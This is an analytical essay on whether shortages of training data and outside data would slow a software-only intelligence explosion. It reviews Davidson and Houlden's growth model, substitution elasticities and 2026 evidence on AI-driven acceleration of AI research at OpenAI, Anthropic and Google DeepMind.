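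Even a deal that benefits both firms can fail. Davidson notes that a firm may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, that employees may resist training their replacements, and that the law may delay some uses of customers' data. An AI company that can't get an industry's records could instead enter the industry itself. Reed thinks this might be the best strategy for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but a new insurer, for example, would have no old claims to learn from.

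Davidson guesses that AI will be able to do most of the work in competitive industries less than a year after a software-only explosion. He expects competition to overcome most of the resistance, because once one firm has replaced much of its staff with cheaper AI, its rivals will struggle to avoid doing the same. A year is too short for two seven-month attempts at recording and training, so the forecast requires the method to work almost immediately. It also requires firms to agree to the arrangement quickly, before any rival has shown that it is profitable. The guess doesn't cover courts, tax offices and many hospitals, which face much less competition.

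## AI research: a field whose experiments already run in the data centre

An AI company can collect data on AI research without another firm's permission, because its own staff are the experts and its own computers run the experiments. It already has the code, the results and much of the discussion about what to try next. If a model is bad at some part of the job, the company can watch it fail at the real task instead of at an imitation. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson says AI systems could then think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, write tests and marking schemes, or build RL environments for the missing skill. Human experts could help with all of this until fairly late in an intelligence explosion.

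Experiments don't use up data either. A researcher comparing two training methods can train both models on the same text, and a colleague can reuse it the next day. Davidson therefore doesn't expect the quantity of data to be much of a limit during a software-only explosion, though he expects some trouble with coverage and quality.

Some experiments in AI research are also very small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as they can on eight chips. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. But METR (2026) warns that training a model with 124 million weights is probably very different from training one with over 100 billion. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at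 large scale.

AI researchers need results from large training runs, which each take about three months. A company can get these results without leaving its data centre, but if each run builds on the one before, it gets only about four a year. More contact with the economy wouldn't relieve this shortage of compute and time.

### A proof that needed no laboratory

Mathematics is the clearest case of progress without physical data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next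 day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had done this before, so nobody could have shown Claude how, and no experiment or customer supplied the answer. A checker like Lean makes mathematics ideal for RL because a model can attempt as many proofs as its developer can afford, and the checker will reject every faulty one, however plausible. The checker also doesn't need to be improved as the proofs get harder.

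Claude still started from centuries of written mathematics, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. AI research also has nothing like Lean. A new training method can work in a hundred small models and fail in a large one, and the only way to find out is to train the large one. Much of AI research also consists of choosing what to try, and even in mathematics Lean doesn't help choose what to prove.

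### How much of past progress was better data

People who forecast a software-only explosion extrapolate from past software progress, which they measure by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. An Epoch AI newsletter post puts the pace at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Erdil and Barnett used a slower pace of three- to fourfold a year. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. The post therefore raises doubt about whether algorithms can have improved that much.

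One explanation is better data. Developers used to train models on raw web pages. Now they filter the text, adjust the mix of subjects, and add a lot of synthetic data aimed at the skills they want. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute.

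Distillation makes software progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute and ignore the compute used for the large model it learned from. Distillation uses little compute to copy abilities that another model already has, so past gains from it are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, which would have to produce abilities that no model has.

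The other explanation is that a few algorithms give larger efficiency gains when developers use more compute. The post describes experiments that compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If this trend continued to runs 100,000 times larger than the biggest one tested, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of that would come from two innovations, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of text. But the trend may not hold at scales so far beyond those tested.

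In its post, Epoch AI gives weight to both explanations and isn't sure that either is enough alone. It leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent progress, because abilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. In the small-model experiment on Patel's website, data likewise accounted for most of the combined gain, about two thirds on a logarithmic scale.

Progress from better data could help or hurt the case for an explosion, depending on where the data came from. Automated researchers can filter text and build practice tasks inside a data centre, and Epoch AI's post suggests that better RL environments alone might even be enough for an explosion. If instead the progress came from paying thousands of specialists to write down what they know, it will slow when they have nothing left to teach.

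### New techniques without tutorials

Davidson expects AI to match people at AI research while still learning much less efficiently than they do. He counts AI as matching people when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI would make up for its inefficiency partly with the enormous amount of material people have produced about today's methods, including billions of lines of code and practice tasks that companies built over several years.

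That material would lose its value as the AI made discoveries. The first might be as important as mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, and later ones as important as the Transformer. Nobody would have written tutorials about any of them, or about the new programming languages and ways of organising research that the AI would probably also invent. The AI might surpass people for a while and then fall back below the human level, because it would understand its own inventions less well than people would. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax". He distinguishes discovering something from understanding it, noting that physicists now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

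Davidson thinks that if an AI wrote a paper on each discovery and added it to the next model's training data, the model would learn little from it, because models learn so inefficiently. The AI would have to produce thousands of varied examples of the technique in use. That takes compute, and models trained purely on synthetic data often do worse than models that also get some human writing. A company could avoid these problems by sticking to familiar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones. Davidson expects companies to teach their models the new techniques instead, through better synthetic data, longer learning in context and more efficient training.

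He gives two different reasons why progress would still accelerate. In the essay's summary, he argues that every new paradigm arrives without a body of writing about it, so each step becomes harder by roughly the same amount. Later he argues that this added difficulty ends once AI can master ideas missing from human writing. The handicap is permanent in the first argument and temporary in the second, but neither would stop an explosion that would otherwise accelerate.

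### Data better than any person's

Davidson's other slowdown concerns what he calls the "human-quality ceiling", which is roughly the best data a company can get from human experts or from things they have built. Examples include an expert's demonstration of how to design an experiment, and a practice task in which a model has to rebuild a complicated program that people wrote. A company can bring its data closer to this ceiling by filtering out bad text, by replacing casual online workers with specialists, as the data supplier Scale AI has done, or by hiring former bankers, as OpenAI did for Project Mercury.

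To go above the ceiling, AI has to make data better than anything it can copy. Davidson describes one method, iterated distillation and amplification. A company gives a model a long time to work on a problem, so that its answer is better than one it could produce quickly. The company then trains the next model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaZero's search and network improved each other in much the same way.

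Davidson thinks progress would continue past the ceiling, because people already build RL environments in which models find solutions better than any person's. The Riemann proof is an extreme case of an answer that no human demonstration could have supplied. But he thinks creating such data is harder than extracting data from experts, and he admits that this makes forecasts based on past progress, including his own, too optimistic. He expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the ceiling, and then accelerate again. The slowdown may be small, since data in many fields is already close to the ceiling and software progress doesn't appear to have slowed there.

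He would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Davidson's conclusion depends on the handicap not growing much from one step to the next. In the explosive case of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the acceleration would stop only if the handicap grew by more than a third with every doubling of software efficiency. The table shows how many months each doubling takes under four assumptions.

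| Doubling | No handicap | Constant 50% handicap | Handicap that levels off | Handicap that keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |

The paradigm tax is probably closest to the handicap that levels off. The first new techniques would be variations on the Transformer, which a model could understand largely from what people have written. Later ones would build on inventions that people never wrote about, so the handicap should grow at first, but it can't exceed the handicap of having no relevant human writing at all. The assumptions in this column are that work with undocumented techniques takes twice as long and that half of the techniques in use change with each doubling. Progress slows at the second doubling, then accelerates. The end point moves from 8 months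 to about 13, which is within Davidson's limit of twice as long.

The human-quality ceiling is more worrying because nothing obvious limits how hard it becomes to make better data. If the burden grows by half each time, as in the last column, the explosion fizzles. Longer practice tasks could cause this. If a model has to practise on tasks twice as long after each doubling of efficiency, the company can run twice as many copies, but each copy takes twice as long to finish. The copies then complete the same number of attempts per month, so practice can't speed up unless the models learn more from each attempt.

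In mathematics, a constant handicap is a reasonable assumption because Lean can check a superhuman proof as reliably as a student's. The assumption is weaker for AI research, where experiments can test a finished training method but somebody has to decide which of many unfinished ideas deserve the compute. If another model makes that decision, it has to improve along with the models it judges. Davidson's claim is plausible for AI research, but it depends on AI getting better at judgement as well as at solving problems.

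### What AI companies measured in 2026

Companies' own records show how much of AI research their models can already do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that by mid-August, its researchers' coding agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had also acquired much more compute.

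OpenAI used an AI classifier to read the records of these sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and decide whether the agent had succeeded. It left out cases with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), an update from 18 November, used a revised method and reported how often agents finished tasks without human help. The table gives its main figures, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them.

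| Research task | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to October | 25% |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The agents improved by more than the table shows if researchers began delegating harder tasks, and by less if researchers learned to avoid the agents' weak spots.

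The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't seem to come from a shortage of outside data. Models were trained on more code than almost anything else, yet they did badly at a coding task. Code that serves models has to fit OpenAI's own machines and be very fast, so public programs are of limited use as examples. OpenAI has plenty of its own examples and could build practice tasks from them.

The overall success rates are much lower than public tests suggest. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates of the task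 length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time with figures from companies' internal records. The METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Some of that difference arises because the figures aren't directly comparable. The METR-based ones are extrapolated from a general index of ability, and employees don't hand over a random sample of their work. But a gap of more than thirtyfold suggests that skill on tidy tasks carries over only partly to messy ones, even in the field AI companies know best. METR (2026) warned in July that an agent might solve many textbook problems in AI research and still be unable to improve a company's highly tuned algorithms.

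### Whether AI has sped up AI progress

Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean making more progress. The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

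Davidson (2026) changed his views in response, though more about when AI research will be automated than about what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, he wrote that AI was already much better at research than he had realised. He became moderately more confident in an explosion, though he still thought it "could go either way". Progress had sped up even though only research labour, not compute, was growing faster, which counts against the view that compute is already a tight limit.

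The same reasoning gives some evidence about data. If a lack of outside data were already tightly limiting AI progress, extra AI labour should have made little difference. But AI companies were also spending billions of dollars a year on outside data during this period, so the speed-up didn't happen with a fixed supply of data.

OpenAI's figures on pre-training show an even sharper change. Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the prediction error of OpenAI's models, leaving out one internal model. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Some of the faster fall may be the catch-up that gw suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the error had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He adds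 that the test text is a small sample and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

Prediction error is also an incomplete measure of ability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same error but scored 127 and 149 on an index of abilities, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to RL (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The reverse happened in 2026, when the error of OpenAI's models broke from its trend but two indices of ability showed no matching break. In a note described in Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

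OpenAI's test uses text from the company's own code. A model that predicts that code better has improved at something close to AI research, but the result is little evidence of how well the same model would predict an insurer's files.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

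In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than an internal index, but both statements could be true. If research problems are getting harder, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

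### Tests of research judgement

Deciding what to work on has the fewest written examples of any part of AI research, and OpenAI's agents do little of it. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' text, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026) by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two of the models scored close to chance, and the third, Astra, scored below it.

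With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would reach 60% about one time in 25, and 60% was the best score among several models. The test gives little reason to think any of these models has research taste. People scored only 77%, so some of the experts' labels may be matters of opinion. TASTE covers only safety research, and models might do better at choosing between two ways to speed up training, where past experiments provide many clear answers.

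METR's researchers tested models on more open-ended work. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, but METR staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

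An AI company can produce data on research taste without outside help. It has records of the ideas people proposed, which ones they tested and what happened. It could also run experiments on ideas that its researchers rejected, so that a model learns from more than the ideas they chose. This should work well for small experiments, which finish quickly. It would work much less well for judging which ideas will matter in a leading model, because the company trains only a few full-scale models a year, and each combines many changes whose separate effects are hard to tell apart.

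### Whether other fields kept up

Models have also improved outside coding, mathematics and AI research, including at controlling robots and completing freelance projects. The best systems still fail at most freelance projects, whereas AI completes nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. These success rates show where AI is more useful today, but the tasks differ too much in difficulty for the rates to show whether progress was slower in one field than in another.

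Epoch AI provides better evidence about pace. It checked whether progress on four measures of ability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared, and found that it did on three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress there may have stayed steady because companies hadn't aimed their recent RL training at that kind of setting.

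If so, the faster progress didn't fully carry over even to another set of programming problems about machine learning. Recent gains outside AI research may then come as much from the practice tasks companies bought for each field as from better general methods. Davidson's plan requires a learning algorithm that needs far less of that practice, and the speed-up so far could have happened without one.

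## How data needs change the estimated size of a software-only explosion

No software-only explosion has happened, so estimates of its size come from mathematical models. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden built one for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60% chance that a software-only explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more chips combined, which was equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power. Three years of progress would therefore be equivalent to having about a thousand times as much.

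### How the model works

The model starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more chips. Three equations describe what happens next:

rate of software improvement = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, which doubles with any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many AI researchers. R is research input, which combines thought (L) with compute for experiments (C). The last equation creates a feedback loop, because better software supplies more thought. The constants a to d set the initial pace.

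The Greek letters determine whether the loop accelerates. λ is 0.6 at the median, because researchers who work side by side partly duplicate one another's efforts. α is 0.5, which gives thought and experiments equal importance. β is 0.25 and represents improvements getting harder to find. Combining the equations gives a simple rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is λ times α, and the returns to software research, r, are p divided by β. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden lower r by a fixed amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at what they call the effective limits of software.

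| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in tenfold steps | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding parallel researchers (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All these values involve guesswork. For r, Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it to about 4 to account for improvements made after pre-training. They then cut it in three steps to 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing and the easiest improvements would already have been made. They made no adjustment for a shortage of data.

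Before the explosion, software doubles about every three months. With the median speed-up of eight, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the next takes about 97% as long. The acceleration stops about a sixth of the way to the limits, where r drops below 1, but progress remains fast for a while. Software normally doubles four times a year and supplies half of overall AI progress, so eight doublings equal one year of overall progress. At the medians, the equations give about 35 doublings in the first year, or about 4.4 years of progress.

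### Where data is hidden in it

Davidson and Houlden define software as every source of AI progress except extra compute, so the term includes training data. When they extrapolate past software progress, they assume that AI researchers can keep improving data about as easily as human researchers did. They admit that this may be too optimistic, since a company might have to use a lot of compute to produce good data, which it didn't need to do in the past.

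The model also represents capability as a single number that measures skill at AI research. It can't represent the kind of AI most of the sceptics expect, which is excellent at designing training methods but very bad at closing a company's accounts.

The role of data is most explicit in estimates of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI to automate research will need 100 to a million times as much compute to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people.

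| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data than a person takes in during a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Better algorithms and coordination (four factors combined) | 81 to 300,000 times |

The three data factors multiply to between 90 and 300 million, so at the top of the range they contribute much more than the other four. Davidson and Houlden reduced the combined upper estimate from 14 tenfold steps to 10 because they suspected they had counted some gains twice.

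If AI companies got none of the gains from data, the limits on software would be roughly 4 to 11.5 orders of magnitude away instead of 6 to 16. At the midpoint, the first year would still contain nearly four years of progress. But ten years of progress in one year would become very unlikely, because software would usually reach its limits first. The assumption about data therefore matters much more for the most extreme forecasts than for the typical one. Removing all three gains is too pessimistic, since companies already train models on far more text than anyone could read.

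A shortage of data could also change the pace of the explosion, and there are at least four ways to model this. Nobody has measured how strong any of them would be, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

### A constant delay

In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson suggests that every step might take 50% longer once AI has outgrown human writing and human experts. The first doubling would then take 17 days instead of 11, but each later doubling would still take about 97% as long as the one before.

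This is equivalent to an initial speed-up of 5.3 instead of 8, well within the model's range of 2 to 32. At the medians, the first year would contain about 3.3 years of progress instead of 4.4. If everything took twice as long, which is the most Davidson expects, the first year would contain about 2.4 years of progress. With the delay he expects, progress would still accelerate, but a typical run could fall below the three-year mark in the headline forecast.

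A fixed wait would slow progress more, as it does in Eth and Davidson's toy model. If each doubling had to wait an extra month for outside results, it would take about 40 days, so the first year would contain only nine doublings, or slightly more than one year of progress. A month is a small delay in today's AI research, but it is almost three times as long as the model's first doubling.

Davidson and Houlden faced a similar problem with training runs, which could also hold up progress if they always took the same time. In one version of the model, the company uses some of its software gains to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. This hardly changed the results. A company can shorten training because better software reduces the computation needed, but better software doesn't make a customer's annual accounts available any sooner.

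### Lower returns

A shortage of data could instead make each doubling of software harder than the last. In the model, r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If half of past software doublings came from data that people supplied, and that supply ran out, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. Each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the one before.

The explosion would start fast but would not last. The first doubling would still take 11 days, and about 12 doublings would occur in the first year, three times the usual number. That amounts to 1.5 years of overall progress. After about 15 months, software would be improving more slowly than it did before AI took over the research.

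Davidson and Houlden assume a log-uniform distribution over their range for r, which gives about a 58% chance that r starts above 1. If a data shortage halved every value in the range, the chance would fall to about 27%. Lowering r is one of the most damaging effects a data shortage could have on the forecast, and it doesn't require an absolute barrier to progress.

It isn't clear whether r should fall by that much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite two opposing views. One is that most progress in algorithms has had the same effect as adding data, which would make real data less of a constraint as algorithms improve. The other, from Beren Millidge, is that most of what is counted as progress in algorithms was actually better data. Even if Millidge is right, r would fall only if automated researchers couldn't produce good data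 themselves. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI might be able to design better RL environments.

In the Forethought essay, Davidson writes that r might also halve because a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from algorithms that work best in ever larger training runs. He says this could "very plausibly block" an explosion. He classifies it as a shortage of compute, but halving r has the same effect on the estimate whatever the cause.

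*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency, meaning how much research work AI can do with a given amount of compute, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. The main estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), so even a small error in the efficiency estimate could mean the true value is below 1. Both were above 1 in 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on noisy data and on a model that leaves out compute for experiments.

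Tadepalli's model doesn't treat data as a separate input either, but it separates the returns on capability from the returns on efficiency, which helps to show which data shortages would matter most. If AI lacked examples of some research tasks, it would take over those tasks later, which would lower the returns on capability. On the main estimate, those returns could fall by about 70% before the explosion stopped. If companies had relied on human-made data to make AI cheaper to run, losing that data would lower the returns on efficiency, and a fall of less than 7% would be enough to stop the explosion. An AI company may therefore be able to manage with few recordings of research meetings, but not with slower progress in the methods that let it run more AI researchers.

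### An input that thought can't replace

In a third version, outside data is an input that stays fixed while thought grows. Economists represent this with a formula that Davidson uses for compute in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*:

Y = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research input, L is thought and K is the fixed input, which can stand for data as well as compute. Both L and K start at 1. The weight w measures how important the fixed input is at the start. ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

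The maximum value of Y depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Barnett borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. As thought (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches w^(1/ρ), which is about 5 with equal weights. Davidson's figure of six comes from rounding ρ to −0.4.

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited thought can multiply research input |
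|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

At an elasticity of 0.7, ten times as much thought raises research input 2.4-fold. Davidson and Houlden's explosion starts with 900 times as much thought, which raises research input about 4.5-fold. The company would therefore be close to the maximum research input on the first day, and the feedback loop could add only another 13% or so. Davidson and Houlden avoid this result by setting the elasticity to 1.

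The maximum applies to the rate of research, not the level of software. With the model's median values for duplicated effort and harder problems, a company that did research at five times today's rate would at first make software progress about 2.6 times as fast, and each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last. That gives about six doublings in the first year instead of four. Software would then keep improving, more and more slowly, until it approached its limits. Erdil and Barnett write that an explosion would fizzle before software became ten times as efficient, which makes most sense as a prediction of when the acceleration would end.

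A serious objection to this calculation is that it assumes today's mix of inputs is balanced. Suppose an AI company had today's chips but only one slow researcher. With equal weights, the formula would imply that adding a million brilliant colleagues could make its research at most five times faster. Real AI companies get much more than five times as much done as that one researcher would. The error comes from giving thought and chips equal weights when the company has far too little thought for its chips.

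Equal weights are at least defensible for compute, because AI companies spend enormous sums on both chips and researchers and want more of each. They are harder to defend for outside data if companies spend much less on it. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research input would rise if the company had 1% more of that input. At the start, w is that percentage. If outside data accounts for a tenth of the budget, w is 0.1, and the same elasticity of 0.7 allows research input to rise about 215-fold instead of fivefold.

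Low spending on outside data would therefore be a fairly strong sign that a lack of data isn't yet holding AI research back as much as a lack of compute is. But spending is a good measure of how useful data is only when companies can buy it. If an insurer refuses to sell its files at any price, the AI company spends nothing on them, however useful they would be. This problem hardly matters for AI research itself, because the company already owns most of the relevant records.

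The elasticity is even less certain than the weight. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it for thought and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their results were inconclusive. There appears to be no estimate for thought and outside data. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of how much AI companies spend on data, and they ask the companies to publish the figures.

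### Research skill first, other fields later

The first three versions slow down AI research. In the fourth, AI research speeds up as much as Davidson and Houlden expect, but other fields have to wait for data.

To describe this possibility, Cunningham and colleagues divide AI's abilities into narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad ability, which helps produce things people want. Only narrow ability is part of the feedback loop. Suppose that whenever algorithms become 1% more efficient, the amount of improvement per month rises by 1.2%. Because 1.2 is more than 1, progress in algorithms accelerates without extra chips or people.

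Broad ability might not accelerate along with algorithms. Better algorithms raise broad ability, but this effect may weaken as the easily learned fields run out. If it weakens by 0.3% with every 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, the figure for broad ability is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in broad ability would slow down while algorithms improved faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data outside AI research could cause this.

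Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether even the narrow loop could sustain itself. They measured ability with an Epoch AI index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, and the index rose by 16 points as that gain appeared, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

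How long the other fields would have to wait depends on why they lack data. Suppose an explosion made learning a thousand times more sample-efficient, so that a job that used to require a million examples needed only a thousand. The table assumes that a company can collect 100 examples a day.

| What the AI has to learn | Time before the gain | Time after the gain |
|---|---|---|
| A job where each result is known at once | 27 years | 10 days |
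| A job where each result takes three months | 27 years and 3 months | 3 months and 10 days |
| Whether a drug works, from a five-year trial | 5 years | 5 years |

Better algorithms almost eliminate the wait in the first case, reduce it to the time it takes to get a result in the second, and make no difference in the third. Office work falls mostly into the first two cases, so Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people in each job could work quickly if the algorithm were good enough. Medicine has many examples of the third.

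A fixed delay doesn't have to slow progress forever. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if AI research effort took a few years to produce new technology, the lag would postpone a decade of very fast progress but not cancel it. If AI designed 1,000 promising drugs a year and companies tested them all in five-year trials, no results would arrive for five years, and then 1,000 would arrive every year. The argument fails when each trial has to build on the result of the last. Three such trials would take fifteen years, however many other trials ran at the same time.

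### Three meanings of size

People who disagree about the size of a software-only explosion often mean different things by "size". They may mean how good AI becomes at AI research, how many other fields it matches or exceeds people in, or how much it changes the economy.

Davidson and Houlden's model measures only progress in AI software. But in discussing their results, they predict AI that is "significantly superhuman in many broad domains". Their equations can't support that prediction because they don't cover any other domains. Even if the 60% forecast is exactly right, AI could still take years to learn medicine. The broader prediction needs a separate argument, which Davidson supplied a year later in his essay on data.

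| | How data enters | Skill at AI research | Breadth of ability | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | A roughly constant delay in research, then a short wait in other fields | Probably a large and fast gain | Soon after the explosion | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |
| Erdil and Barnett | Experimental results as an input that thought can't replace | Progress limited by chips | Grows as companies deploy AI | Very large, but mainly from automating ordinary work |
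| Reed | Other fields wait for deployment | Automation likely, with some delay from data | Slow | Depends on deployment |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Several possibilities, including a wait in other fields | Not yet self-sustaining, but getting closer | Likely to lag behind research | Uneven across industries |

Reed's main argument is about breadth, so it doesn't conflict with a high estimate of research skill. But he also told Transformer that data needs would slow the explosion in AI research, because an AI must first learn how to do research. This prediction also applies to the first column of results, but the evidence for it is weaker because AI companies can record their own researchers and run their own experiments.

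Davidson and Reed mainly disagree about how long after an explosion in research skill AI would gain broad ability. Davidson expects months in competitive industries, while Reed expects several years. We can't choose between these estimates using a model that combines research skill and broad ability into one number.

The economic effect of AI depends more on the range of work it can do than on its research skill. In Epoch AI's March 2025 article, Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of American output to labour at around 0.6, probably about five times the figure for research. At those values, an AI that doubled the effective amount of labour throughout the economy would raise output by about half, even with no new machines, while doubling research alone would raise it by about 9%. A huge gain in research skill might therefore have little effect on the economy at first, though these figures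 exclude later discoveries, which could eventually be worth far more.

Broad ability also has no economic effect until people use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A large economic effect would also require physical expansion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls a rapid and sustained acceleration in this expansion an industrial explosion, and treats it as a separate process driven by new technology. An explosion in AI's research skill could be complete within a year using existing chips, but an industrial explosion would require building factories first.
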